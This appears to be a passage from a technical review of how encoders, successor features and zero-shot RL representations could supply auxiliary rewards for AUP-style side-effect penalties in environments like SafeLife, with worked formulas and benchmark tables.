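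The theory's assumptions fail in this case. A symmetric $M$ means that the agent is as likely to go from one state to another as to come back, but a broken vase stays broken. In most of Tang and colleagues' simulations without symmetry, training still captured much of the structure, but they also built a three-state example in which it learned almost nothing. To fix this, they train a second encoder that predicts backwards in time. The theory also gives all states equal weight, whereas broken vases will be rare in most data.

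### Guards against collapse

Besides the stop-gradient and the slow-moving copy, many methods add a term that penalizes collapse directly. Bagatella and colleagues use an orthonormality term, which for a batch of $B$ states is

$$\frac{1}{2B(B-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(\phi(s_i)^\top\phi(s_j)\big)^2 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \lVert\phi(s_i)\rVert^2$$

The first part pushes different states' features towards right angles, and the second rewards long feature vectors. With 50 features, the term's minimum is about −25, while a constant encoder can't get below −0.5. With one feature, the minimum is also −0.5, so the term doesn't prevent the encoder from being constant.

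A variance penalty closes this gap. For features $z_1, \dots, z_d$ and a threshold $v$, it is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\big(0,\; v - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j)}\big)$$

so a feature that doesn't vary across the batch costs the full $v$. A companion term usually discourages features from duplicating each other. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, keep the variance penalty but stop subtracting the mean in the companion term, because doing so removes the constant pattern, which they argue an encoder needs to capture the environment's global dynamics. An impact penalty has no use for that pattern, since any constant cancels when it compares an action with the no-op. Their method raised the score of one control algorithm by about 22% when it trained 20 times on each new step of experience. This suggests that heavy reuse of data makes self-predictive features unstable, which is relevant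 if designers train an encoder for a long time on a small set of random frames.

*LeWorldModel* replaces these guards with one. It projects the features onto 1,024 random directions and penalizes any projection whose values don't follow a bell curve. It needs no stop-gradient or slow-moving copy and has one loss weight to tune, compared with six for the closest earlier method.

All of these guards measure variation across a batch, which normally mixes many episodes. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) gives a simple counterexample. Suppose every video has its own fixed background noise, and the encoder copies a few of the noisy pixels and ignores everything else. The features stay the same throughout each video, so the prediction error is zero. They vary from video to video and are independent of each other, so the variance penalty and its companion term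 are zero too. *H-JEPA* (2026) calls this slow-feature collapse and argues that the loss favors such encoders rather than just allowing them.

The table applies these formulas to three bad encoders. The last column assumes that the data contains many different levels.

| Guard | Zero for every state | One feature, constant but not zero | Constant within each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient with a fast predictor | prevents it in theory | allows it | allows it |
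| Orthonormality term | penalizes it | allows it | allows it |
| Variance penalty | penalizes it | penalizes it | allows it |
| Bell-curve penalty | penalizes it | penalizes it | allows it |
| Negatives from other levels | penalize it | penalize it | reward it |
| Negatives from the same episode | penalize it | penalize it | penalize it |

*H-JEPA* adds a second task for self-predictive encoders, inferring the agent's action from two consecutive observations. This worked well in the 2022 moving-dot experiments but failed when there were more dots to track, because the features captured only the dot the agent controlled. That is a serious drawback for a penalty meant to protect other objects. Computing the variance penalty separately within each episode might be simpler, and is in line with the 2022 paper's suggestion of a constraint that stops features from being constant over time. *AVL-JEPA*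 (2026) treats the selective loss of information about cause and effect as an open problem, separate from full collapse.

### Compared with reconstruction

The moving-dot experiments also included encoders trained to reconstruct the image. When the background changed in every frame, the contrastive encoder and the one with a variance penalty matched or beat reconstruction, and needed no retuning as the noise got stronger. When the background was fixed, reconstruction still worked well at all but the highest noise levels, while the other two failed. Adding a single motionless dot also lowered performance.

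SafeLife has both kinds of distraction. Its spawners keep producing random yellow cells, which a reconstructing encoder has to model but the newer encoders may be able to ignore. Its layouts are fixed within a level, which favours reconstruction. The Atari results showed a similar split: contrastive encoders favoured features that vary a lot, such as a clock, while image-generating methods favoured large objects. Anand and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, but neither is well suited to a small object that almost never breaks.

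Dropping the decoder would save little computing time, since training the whole VAE added only about half a GPU-hour to Turner and colleagues' runs. In return, designers have other settings to get right:

- **Batch size.** With 7 negatives, 3 bits of information can be enough to pick out the true partner. With 255 negatives it takes about 8, so small batches give the encoder little reason to capture fine detail.
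- **Augmentation.** Some contrastive methods use two altered versions of one image as a positive pair, which teaches the encoder to ignore whatever the alteration changes. Random colour changes would be a bad choice in SafeLife, where colour distinguishes the red cells the agent should remove from the green ones it should leave alone.
- **Target updates.** If the slow-moving copy never updates, the encoder just learns to predict the features of a random network. If it updates at every step, only the stop-gradient is left to prevent collapse.

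### A penalty built on a collapsed encoder

A constant encoder makes the penalty zero for every action, so raising $\lambda$ has no effect. For example, if the auxiliary reward is 0.5 in every state, then at Turner and colleagues' discount of 0.97 every action, including the no-op, has an auxiliary value of $0.5/(1-0.97) = 16.7$.

The training logs would look normal, because the Q-network fits a constant reward almost perfectly and the impact penalty would detect no harm. In SafeLife, the side effect score would expose the problem, but outside a benchmark there may be no such score.

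Slow-feature collapse is harder to spot because the features vary between levels. The auxiliary reward might be 0.2 throughout one level and 0.9 throughout another, giving auxiliary values of 6.7 and 30. A plot of these values over many levels would show a reasonable spread, even though all actions within each level would have the same value.

The one exception occurs if reaching the exit ends the auxiliary reward. Exiting then lowers the auxiliary value from 16.7 to about 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the resulting penalty is about 1.6, which is more than the one point the agent earns for leaving, so the only action the penalty discourages is finishing the level.

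Partial collapse weakens the penalty without removing it. If the features vary a hundredth as much as they should, an action that ought to change an auxiliary value by 4 changes it by only 0.04. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 100 would restore the size of the penalty but also multiply the Q-network's errors by 100. If those errors are typically around 0.05, most of the penalty would be noise.

Two easy checks would catch most of these failures before the agent starts its task. One is to measure how much the features vary within single episodes instead of across the whole dataset. The other is to have a scripted agent break things and see whether the penalty rises.

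## What do successor features add?

Successor features turn the output of an existing encoder, $\phi$, into auxiliary values for many rewards at once, so the agent doesn't need a separate Q-network for each reward. This takes very little compute if the same policy is used for every reward. But AUP uses the best policy for each reward, and the known ways of approximating that add computation or error. Nobody seems to have published a side effect penalty built on successor features or on their older form, the successor representation, so the claims below about penalties are derivations and inferences.

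### From features to values

Choose an encoder $\phi$ and a policy $\pi$. The successor features of action $a$ in state $s$ are the discounted sum of all the features the agent can expect to see if it takes $a$ and then follows $\pi$:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

With $d$ latent features, $\psi$ is a list of $d$ numbers. If one feature tracked paint on the factory floor, the matching entry of $\psi$ would be the discounted amount of paint the agent expects from now on. Splitting off the first term of the sum gives the Bellman equation

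$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action $\pi$ picks there. This is the usual equation for a Q-function with features in place of the reward. In principle, then, any method that learns a policy's Q-function can also learn $\psi$, as Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017) point out in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*.

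An auxiliary reward has the form $r_w = w\cdot\phi$, and $w$ stays the same over time, so it can move outside the sum:

$$Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot\psi^\pi(s,a)$$

Barreto and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes and sells several goods on a stable production line while prices vary. The features describe the goods and the weights are the prices, so when prices change, the agent can value its current behaviour by taking the dot product of its successor features and the new prices.

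If $\phi$ is the one-hot encoding, each entry of $\psi$ is the discounted number of visits to one state. This is the successor representation, which dates from 1993. Relative reachability is the existing side effect penalty most similar to it. Relative reachability also assigns every state a discounted number, but that number is based on the agent taking the best route to each state, whereas the successor representation is based on a single policy.

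### A penalty for all rewards at once

For one reward and one fixed policy, the AUP penalty (leaving out $\lambda$) becomes

$$\big|Q^\pi_w(s,a)-Q^\pi_w(s,\varnothing)\big| = |w\cdot\Delta|, \qquad \Delta = \psi^\pi(s,a)-\psi^\pi(s,\varnothing)$$

The difference vector $\Delta$ doesn't depend on $w$, which makes it possible to average over every reward the encoder can define. If the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then $w\cdot\Delta$ is also normal, with mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to the length of $\Delta$. The average size of such a number is

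$$\mathbb{E}_w|w\cdot\Delta| = \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\lVert\Delta\rVert \approx 0.80\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

(The $\pi$ under the root is the number, not the policy.) If $\Delta = (0.3, -0.4)$, its length is 0.5 and the average penalty is about 0.40.

The ordinary AUP penalty estimates such an average by sampling a few rewards, as Turner notes. For a fixed policy, the formula gives the average exactly, whereas sampling adds noise. In this example, the average penalty is 0.40, and the penalty from a single random reward has a standard deviation of 0.30. Averaging 30 rewards still leaves a standard deviation of about 0.05.

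With normally distributed weights, effects on different features also stop cancelling out. The average penalty is 0.40 for a difference of either $(0.3, -0.4)$ or $(0.3, 0.4)$. With weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as in SafeLife, it is 0.125 for the first and 0.35 for the second. Differences in scale between features remain a problem, because a change in a feature with a small range adds little to the length of $\Delta$.

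### The problem of the fixed policy

In the five-cell corridor from earlier, the encoder outputs $x/4$, the discount is 0.9, and the agent stands at cell 2 when a crate gets stuck at cell 3. With a single feature and $w = 1$, the discounted sum of that feature is also the value of the state. It depends heavily on the policy:

| Policy | Corridor open | Crate stuck at cell 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
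| Walk right (best for this reward) | 9.275 | 5 | 4.275 |
| Move left, move right or stay, each with probability 1/3 | 5 | 3.125 | 1.875 |
| Stand still | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Walk left | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0 |

If the agent would never have gone right, it loses nothing when the crate blocks the way, so a penalty based on its policy misses the crate. A broken vase is easier to detect if the vase has its own feature. When that feature drops permanently from 1 to 0, its entry in $\psi$ falls by $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ under any policy that would have left the vase intact. A fixed policy therefore works for damage that the encoder represents directly, but can miss damage that matters only because it limits where the agent can go.

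Using a fixed policy's value can also make the penalty too large. Stepping from cell 2 to cell 1 lowers the best achievable value by only 0.68, because the agent can walk back. If the fixed policy is to stand still, the same step lowers the value by 2.5. The penalty is then large even for a change that is easy to undo, which AUP would penalize only lightly.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* discusses a similar choice of policy for penalties that simulate the future. If the simulated agent does nothing after its first action, an agent that jumps can't prepare for its landing. The paper suggests using the agent's current policy instead. With successor features, the penalty would then depend on what the agent will do, but AUP is meant to measure what it could do. The agent would also have to keep relearning $\psi$ as its policy improved.

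### Matching the policy to the reward

Universal successor features make $w$ an input to the network. Its output, $\psi(s,a,w)$, predicts the features the agent would see under the best policy for $w$, so the penalty for one reward is

$$\big|w\cdot\big(\psi(s,a,w)-\psi(s,\varnothing,w)\big)\big|$$

The difference vector now varies with $w$, so the formula for the average no longer applies and the designer has to sample rewards again. But each extra sample requires only one more pass through the network.

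The remaining error comes from weights unlike those the network trained on. Multiplying $w$ by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the network only has to learn about the direction of $w$. With one feature there are two directions, but with 64 features, two random directions are usually close to perpendicular. A newly drawn $w$ will rarely resemble any particular $w$ from training, so the penalty depends on how well the network generalizes.

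Generalized policy improvement, which Barreto and colleagues introduced, uses a library of policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, each with its own successor features. For a new $w$, the agent rates each action by the best of the stored policies,

$$\max_i\; w\cdot\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

and picks the action with the highest rating. An AUP-style penalty could compare this maximum for an action and for the no-op. In the corridor, a library with "walk right" and "walk left" is enough for every $w$, positive or negative.

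Since the agent could actually follow any stored policy, the maximum never exceeds the optimal value, provided the successor features are accurate. It can fall short, though, and by different amounts for the action and the no-op, so the penalty could come out too large or too small. Barreto and colleagues prove that, compared with the best policy for $w$, an agent acting this way loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\varepsilon\Big)$$

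Here $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector, the $w_j$ are the weights for which the stored policies are optimal, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated values. At SafeLife's discount of 0.97, the factor in front is about 67. If $\phi_{\max}$ and the length of $w$ are both 1, all values lie between about −33 and 33. A stored $w_j$ at a distance of 0.1 from $w$ limits the loss to 6.7, a tenth of that range.

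With 64 features and 100 stored policies for random directions, the nearest $w_j$ would typically be more than 1 away, and the bound would guarantee nothing. The bound describes the worst case, and the real loss may be much smaller. Still, the bound suggests that a small library of policies is safer with a few features than with many.

### What it would save

For each auxiliary reward in SafeLife, Turner and colleagues trained a Q-network for 1 million steps. Eight rewards therefore took 8 million steps, about twice the 3.9 million that the agent spent on its task. They acknowledge that separate training may use a lot of resources, and suggest off-policy learning, in which the agent learns about one policy from experience it collected under another.

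| Method | What the agent has to learn | Cost of one more reward | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Q-networks | a policy and a Q-network per reward | 1 million steps | few rewards in the sample |
| Successor features, fixed policy | one network with $d$ outputs per action | a dot product | wrong policy for most rewards |
| Universal successor features | one network that also takes $w$ as input | a pass through the network | unfamiliar $w$ |
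| Generalized policy improvement | $n$ policies and their successor features | $n$ dot products | $w$ far from the stored ones |

Using the random policy would require the least extra training. The SafeLife agent already spends 100,000 steps acting at random to collect images for the VAE. If it also recorded its actions and the order of the images, the same data could train $\psi$, though nobody has tested whether 100,000 steps would be enough. A library requires more training. If each policy takes 1 million steps, $n$ policies need about as much training as $n$ separate Q-networks, but they also give estimates for rewards outside the original set.

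Successor features save hardly anything with one latent feature, the default in SafeLife, because every reward is then a multiple of the same number and one Q-network for each sign covers them all. They become useful with several latent features, but the SafeLife agents had trouble learning to pursue the rewards those features gave. With a fixed policy, the agent wouldn't have to learn to pursue them. Running the 16-feature and 64-feature encoders this way could help show whether larger latents are really worse or whether their Q-networks were just badly trained.

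Some features don't need a network for $\psi$. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) uses eigenvectors of the transition matrix as base features, so each successor feature is its base feature multiplied by a constant. For features of states, the constant is $1/(1-\gamma\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the eigenvalue. At a discount of 0.9, this is about 4.7 for the agent's position in the corridor (eigenvalue 0.87) and about 9.2 for a vase that breaks with 1% probability per step. A change in the vase feature therefore counts about twice as much as an equal change in the position feature. This shortcut applies to only one policy and requires finding the eigenvectors. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) stresses that the choice of base features is crucial, and methods such as forward-backward representations learn them specially.

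### Learning the features at the same time

Successor features are fairly easy to define once $\phi$ is fixed. Training $\phi$ and $\psi$ together from images is harder, because the usual loss, the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, has a trivial solution. If $\psi$ is a constant $c$ and $\phi$ is $(1-\gamma)c$, then

$$(1-\gamma)c+\gamma c-c=0$$

and the loss is zero in every state. Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, prove this and also observed it in a grid with two rooms, where the successor features of different inputs became almost parallel. In a penalty, this collapse would make $\Delta$ zero for every action.

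Earlier remedies include reconstructing the image, pushing features towards right angles, and training the encoder in advance. Chua and colleagues instead use the task reward $R$, with two losses:

$$L_w=\tfrac12\big(R-\mathrm{sg}(\phi(s'))\cdot w\big)^2$$

$$L_\psi=\tfrac12\Big(R+\gamma\max_{a'}\psi(s',a',w)\cdot w-\psi(s,a,w)\cdot w\Big)^2$$

The first loss trains only $w$ to predict the reward from the features, and a stop-gradient ($\mathrm{sg}$) keeps it from changing the encoder. Learning got worse without the stop-gradient. The second loss trains the encoder and $\psi$ to predict the task's value. Constant features can't minimize these losses, because the reward differs between states.

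Chua and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds, a 3D four-room environment, and simulated walking robots, mostly by having agents alternate between two tasks. Agents using it learned at least as well as those using the earlier remedies, and reconstruction and orthogonality losses often slowed learning. When random actions replaced at least 30% of the agent's choices in two of the four rooms, only agents using the new method still learned the second task well.

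This is probably the wrong remedy for an impact penalty, though, because training on the task reward does little to make the encoder represent side effects.

A second problem is that $L_\psi$ depends on $\psi$ only through its dot product with the task's own $w$. If $w = (1, 0)$, the second entry of $\psi$ can be anything without affecting the loss. A penalty with other weights would use that entry, so good performance on the task doesn't show that the auxiliary values are right. Chua and colleagues do argue that their method learns true successor features, and in their tests a decoder could recover the environment's dynamics from them quite accurately.

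A designer can avoid both problems by training or choosing the encoder first, freezing it, and then learning $\psi$ with the usual loss. SafeLife already treats the VAE this way. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) also starts from given features and reports no collapse, and it leaves joint training to future work.

Freezing $\phi$ doesn't guarantee that $\psi$ will converge. Standard training treats the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as a constant at each update, so it can oscillate or diverge when a neural network represents $\psi$ (Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi, 2026, *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*). The resulting error in $\psi$ would add to the $\varepsilon$ in the bound above, where an error of 0.1 in every value already allows a loss of 6.7.

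Their method adjusts both sides of the equation. They prove that it converges under certain conditions, and it got the highest final return in all five of their test domains. In a random environment, the method has a bias equal to the variance of the target. Averaging over $N$ possible next states divides this bias by $N$. SafeLife's spawners would make this averaging worthwhile, but it requires a simulator or model that can repeat the same step several times.

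Even accurate successor features go out of date if the environment changes. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) extends the 2024 method to environments that drift, such as a floor that gradually gets more or less slippery. The extended method keeps several copies of the network that change at different speeds, and the slow copies hold back the fast one. This worked better than resetting parts of the network to help it adapt or applying the same technique to Q-values. A SafeLife-style penalty with a frozen auxiliary Q-function cannot adapt to such drift.

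### Successor features in safety research

Existing safety work with successor features mostly assumes that the designer can specify what is harmful. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) deals with constraints that carry over between tasks. *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with agents that must balance several objectives safely.

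The closest recent experiment is in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026). The agent crosses a small maze and incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside a forbidden area, with a budget of 5. It learns one set of successor features, and separate weights turn them into expected reward and expected cost. In a maze with one room, it reached the goal within budget about 70% of the time, while the best rival methods did so over 80% of the time. With two and three rooms, it succeeded over 60% and over 30% of the time, respectively, more often than any rival. Girstl and colleagues tuned their own method but ran most of the others with default settings, so the comparison probably favors theirs.

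When they moved the forbidden area, the agent could adapt its route after relearning only the reward and cost weights. But when they swapped the forbidden and permitted areas, further training of the whole network sometimes made things worse, unless the encoder had first trained on random positions from the entire maze. They suspect that the agent had no good features for places it had learned to avoid. An agent with an impact penalty could have the same problem, because the better it avoids damage, the less it learns about what damaged states look like.

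## Which features support the widest range of rewards?

In zero-shot reinforcement learning (RL), an agent first learns about its environment without any reward, then has to do well on whatever reward the designers reveal, with no further training. This requires features that can express many different rewards, so zero-shot RL provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison of encoders for AUP. Forward-backward representations and Laplacian features did best in the first systematic comparison, in 2023, but results from later benchmarks conflict with it and with each other. All of these studies measure task performance, which is weak evidence about whether an auxiliary value drops when something breaks.

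### How the test works

The agent gets a fixed set of recorded transitions (state, action, next state). From these it learns an encoder $\phi$ and universal successor features, which give a policy for every weight vector $w$. The designers then reveal a reward $r$, usually as about 10,000 states labelled with their rewards, and linear regression finds the $w$ for which $w\cdot\phi(s)$ best fits $r(s)$. The agent follows the policy for that $w$. This policy is optimal if the features can express $r$ exactly and training went perfectly. If the features can't express $r$ exactly, the agent pursues the closest reward they can express.

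AUP could use the same method without the regression, because it draws $w$ at random. Features that can express many rewards would then give it varied auxiliary goals.

Touati and colleagues compared ten kinds of base features and forward-backward representations. Every method used the same algorithm for learning policies, so the main difference was where the features came from. The 13 tasks were a four-room maze with 20 goals, counted as one task, and four tasks for each of three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot). The agents saw positions and speeds, not images. Touati and colleagues repeated each test with data from three exploration methods and with ten random seeds, and divided each score by that of an agent trained on the real reward with the same data.

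Forward-backward representations reached 81% of this supervised score, and Laplacian features reached 74%. The table shows unscaled scores out of 1,000 for eight of the methods, averaged over the three datasets and the tasks in each environment.

| Source of features | Maze | Walker | Cheetah | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 16 | 225 | 311 | 534 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 444 | 384 | 468 |
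| Inferring the action | 6 | 579 | 563 | 164 |
| Predicting the next state | 10 | 589 | 447 | 529 |
| Predicting the next features | 11 | 404 | 188 | 448 |
| Contrastive | 256 | 112 | 147 | 153 |
| Laplacian | 570 | 594 | 419 | 449 |
| Forward-backward | 482 | 640 | 533 | 506 |

Random features scored highest of these eight on the four-legged robot but failed almost completely in the maze. Some of the averages also combine very different results across datasets. Contrastive features scored 736 in the maze with one dataset and below 20 with the other two, and self-predictive features scored 76 on the walker with one dataset and over 500 with the others. Touati and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for all methods and tuned it by hand on the walker, so a low score may partly reflect unsuitable settings.

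### Good coordinates, bad goals

The failures in the maze are the most useful result for choosing auxiliary rewards. The agent is a point, and both an autoencoder and an encoder trained to predict the next state can satisfy their objectives by copying its coordinates $(x, y)$. But a reward of the form $ax + by$ increases steadily in one direction, so it is always highest at the edge of the maze and can't make a spot in the middle the goal.

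The corridor from earlier has the same problem. With $x/4$ as the only feature, the agent can have only two goals, the right end and the left end. An impact penalty built on raw coordinates would detect a crate that blocks the way to a far corner, but it could miss one that seals off a small room in the middle.

Touati and colleagues also give an example of features that work much better. Suppose $n$ cells form a ring and the agent can step in either direction. One-hot features need $n$ numbers to make every cell a possible goal, but these two are enough:

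$$\phi(s) = \big(\cos(2\pi s/n),\ \sin(2\pi s/n)\big)$$

Setting $w = \phi(g)$ makes cell $g$ the agent's goal. The reward is $\cos(2\pi(s-g)/n)$, which is 1 at the goal and falls off on both sides. With 12 cells, it is 0.87 next to the goal and −1 opposite it. On a grid with $d$ dimensions, $2d$ such features allow any cell to be the goal.

A randomly drawn $w$ puts the goal at a random place on the ring, so the auxiliary values AUP gets from a few draws would depend on many different routes. These values still wouldn't depend on a vase on a shelf beside the ring, because neither feature responds to it.

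The maze problem can be detected before training any policy by counting how many independent directions the features vary in, as Touati and colleagues did. In the maze, the five methods that failed on every dataset used between 15% and 38% of their 100 dimensions, while the rest used all of them. However, using all the dimensions doesn't guarantee good features. The self-predictive encoder did so on the walker with the same dataset that led to a score of 76.

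### Laplacian features

The sine and cosine are the ring's Laplacian features. To define these in general, treat each state as a point and each possible move as a link between two points. The Laplacian features are the patterns over states that change as little as possible across a link, subject to being independent of each other. An encoder can learn them by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi(s_t)-\phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

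together with an orthonormality term like the one some self-predictive methods use. If moves in both directions are equally common, these are the same slow patterns that self-predictive encoders tend towards. Laplacian training averages the two directions, so it doesn't need that assumption.

Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, prove how well the first $k$ patterns can stand in for a full reward. Let $\lVert r\rVert_G$ measure how much the reward changes across links, and let $\lambda_{k+1}$ be the eigenvalue of the first pattern left out, which is larger for patterns that change faster. The error in the optimal value is then at most

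$$\frac{\lVert r\rVert_G}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{\lambda_{k+1}}}$$

A few patterns therefore cover rewards that vary smoothly, while a reward confined to a few states needs many.

Smoothness here depends on the links between states, not on how many pixels change, so a smooth feature can still detect a small broken object. Suppose a vase breaks during an episode and stays broken for the remaining 500 steps. A feature that separates "intact" from "broken" changes only once. If we scale it to have a variance of 1, its average squared change per step is about $1/500 = 0.002$. On the same scale, the slowest feature of the agent's position in the corridor has an average squared change of about 0.25, so the vase feature has the lower loss.

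This doesn't depend much on how many episodes contain a broken vase. If breakage is ten times rarer, the feature changes ten times less often, but keeping its variance at 1 makes each squared change ten times larger, so the two effects cancel.

The networks used in practice limit this advantage. Touati and colleagues fix the length of the feature vector at $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$ for the simulated bodies, so no single feature can exceed 7.1. A feature that separates broken vases from intact ones can therefore reach a variance of 1 only if broken vases make up at least about 2% of the data. Below that share, the orthonormality term puts less pressure on the encoder to represent broken vases.

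### Forward-backward representations

A forward-backward representation learns the base features and their successor features together. It consists of two networks. The backward network $B(s')$ turns a possible future state into a list of numbers. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ does the same for the current state and action, given a vector $z$ that selects a policy. Training makes the dot product

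$$F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')$$

approximate how often the agent will visit $s'$ later if it takes action $a$ and then follows policy $z$. (The count discounts later visits and is relative to how common $s'$ is in the data.) Two states get similar outputs from $B$ if the agent tends to reach them from the same places with the same policies.

When the designers reveal a reward, $z$ is the average of $r(s)B(s)$ over the data, and the value of an action is $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. This method avoids the simplest form of collapse, in which both networks output zero, because the training objective requires the product of $F$ and $B$ to match real visits.

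For AUP, this is a convenient format. The penalty for one auxiliary reward would be

$$\big|\big(F(s,a,z)-F(s,\varnothing,z)\big)\cdot z\big|$$

and one pair of networks would supply it for every $z$. Each $z$ has its own policy, trained to be the best for its reward, so the crate in the corridor would count for the rewards it affects. Touati and colleagues drew half of their training vectors in random directions and chose the other half to match the goal of reaching a random state. A penalty could draw from the same mixture and so avoid unfamiliar inputs. Nobody seems to have tried this.

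The values may be inaccurate, though. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that if there are fewer features than state-action pairs, the error in the optimal value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. They also trained the method in an environment with just three states and three actions. After 100,000 training steps, the method's estimates of future visits still had an error of 0.04. They suspect this error comes from a circular dependence, since the policies depend on $F$ and $F$ has to predict where those policies lead.

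The proposed alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, predicts visits only under the policy that collected the data, then picks the action with the highest predicted value. In the same environment, its errors fell below $10^{-7}$ within 40,000 steps. But its values describe what the data-collecting policy would achieve, which brings back the problem of the fixed policy. This more stable method is therefore less suitable for AUP, unless a designer trains better values on top of it.

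*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) shows that forward-backward representations also overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. Predicted values rose as the datasets got smaller and poorer, even though the agents did badly. In one test, Jeen removed every leftward move from the data. The standard method then failed to reach either of two goals, while a version that lowers the value of unseen actions reached both.

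Overestimation could hide damage, because recorded data often lacks destructive actions such as smashing something. The cautious version would make unfamiliar actions look worse, so the penalty would discourage them even when they are harmless. That is probably the better error for an impact penalty, but the agent might end up doing nothing, because the no-op will be familiar.

### How the ranking changed

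Bagatella and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2025, with 65 tasks and 13 datasets, each with both state and image inputs. Their self-predictive method, TD-JEPA, predicts features far into the future under many policies, so its predictor also provides successor features. It trains one encoder to provide input to the policies and another to define the rewards, and an impact penalty would use the second. They motivate this separation with the example of a robot in a building, which needs its joint positions to walk but whose goals depend on the layout of the rooms.

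The table gives average results for two kinds of task. In the control tasks, agents move a body or a point, and the maximum score is 1,000. In the object tasks, a robot arm must put cubes and other objects into a given arrangement, and the score is the success rate. HILP learns features whose distances reflect how long it takes to get from one state to another, and ICVF factorizes future visits differently from forward-backward representations.

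| Method | Control, states | Control, images | Objects, states | Objects, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 591 | 293 | 7% | 20% |
| Forward-backward | 648 | 456 | 17% | 18% |
| ICVF | 619 | 439 | 22% | 11% |
| HILP | 620 | 391 | 35% | 16% |
| Self-predictive, next step | 619 | 514 | 14% | 22% |
| Self-predictive, next step, orthogonal | 610 | 526 | 12% | 19% |
| Self-predictive, many steps | 645 | 582 | 29% | 22% |
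| TD-JEPA | 661 | 629 | 23% | 22% |

The methods perform about equally well when control agents observe states. When the agents observe images, every self-predictive method beats forward-backward representations, and Laplacian features do worst. The 2023 ranking may therefore be a poor guide for an agent that learns its auxiliary rewards from a game screen, as in SafeLife.

The object tasks are closer to what an impact penalty needs, because the features have to distinguish between arrangements of things other than the agent. Most methods did badly on them, and nearly all the successes with images came from a task with a single cube. With two cubes, no method succeeded more than 3% of the time from images, and only HILP got above 5% from states, reaching 20%. The failures could come from the policies as well as the features, since moving two cubes is hard even with a perfect reward.

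Three papers from 2026 make the answer less clear. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi et al., 2026) introduced the orthogonal self-predictive method in the table. It found that in ordinary self-prediction, the features of different states grow more alike during training, even with a stop-gradient and a slow-moving target. This isn't full collapse, but it narrows the set of rewards the features can express. Adding an orthogonality term with a weight of only 0.01 significantly improved the scores.

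Their method beat the alternatives on five of six tasks with narrow data. They say this is because its encoder only has to predict what follows the recorded actions, while other methods, such as forward-backward representations, also train on actions that may not be in the data. This matters for a penalty whose designers collect data by acting randomly.

The same paper did not repeat the one good result for random features. On the four-legged robot, with data from the same exploration method, random features averaged 685 in the 2023 comparison and 171 in this paper, while forward-backward representations fell only from 606 to 554. Jajoo and colleagues used 512 features where Touati and colleagues used 50, but it isn't clear that this explains the drop.

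Zheng and colleagues compared their method, one-step forward-backward learning, with their reimplementations of six earlier methods in ten domains. Their method was best or nearly best in five domains and beat ordinary forward-backward learning in eight, though often by less than the spread between runs. ICVF was clearly best on the walker, and HILP on several of the maze and object tasks. The reimplemented TD-JEPA averaged 316 on the walker, while Bagatella and colleagues had reported 785. Both figures are for agents that see states. The gap is about five times the difference between the best and worst methods in Bagatella and colleagues' own walker results for such agents, so the implementation and settings may matter more than the choice of features.

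Chandrasekar and Machado compared only Laplacian features and forward-backward representations, on 12 tasks with 30 runs each, and found no significant difference between them. Adding more Laplacian features stopped helping somewhere between 20 and 50. On the four-legged robot, a single feature did best. It tracked the height of the torso, which all four tasks depend on, and adding more features made learning harder.

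This result resembles the one in SafeLife, where one latent feature also led to the fewest side effects. The reason is easier to see here, since the tasks were so similar that one number was enough for all of them. Features can therefore get a high zero-shot score without covering much of the environment.

### What carries over to an impact penalty

The two problems are linked in theory. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* studies which features give the best average performance on random rewards when the agent's policy stays close to a reference policy. The best features are the rewards with the largest advantages for their size, where an action's advantage is how much better it is than the reference policy's average choice. The same features are best for reaching random goals, for dense random rewards and for a few rewards scattered over random states. With a discount near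 1, they describe long-range structure, which may explain why Laplacian and forward-backward features did well in 2023.

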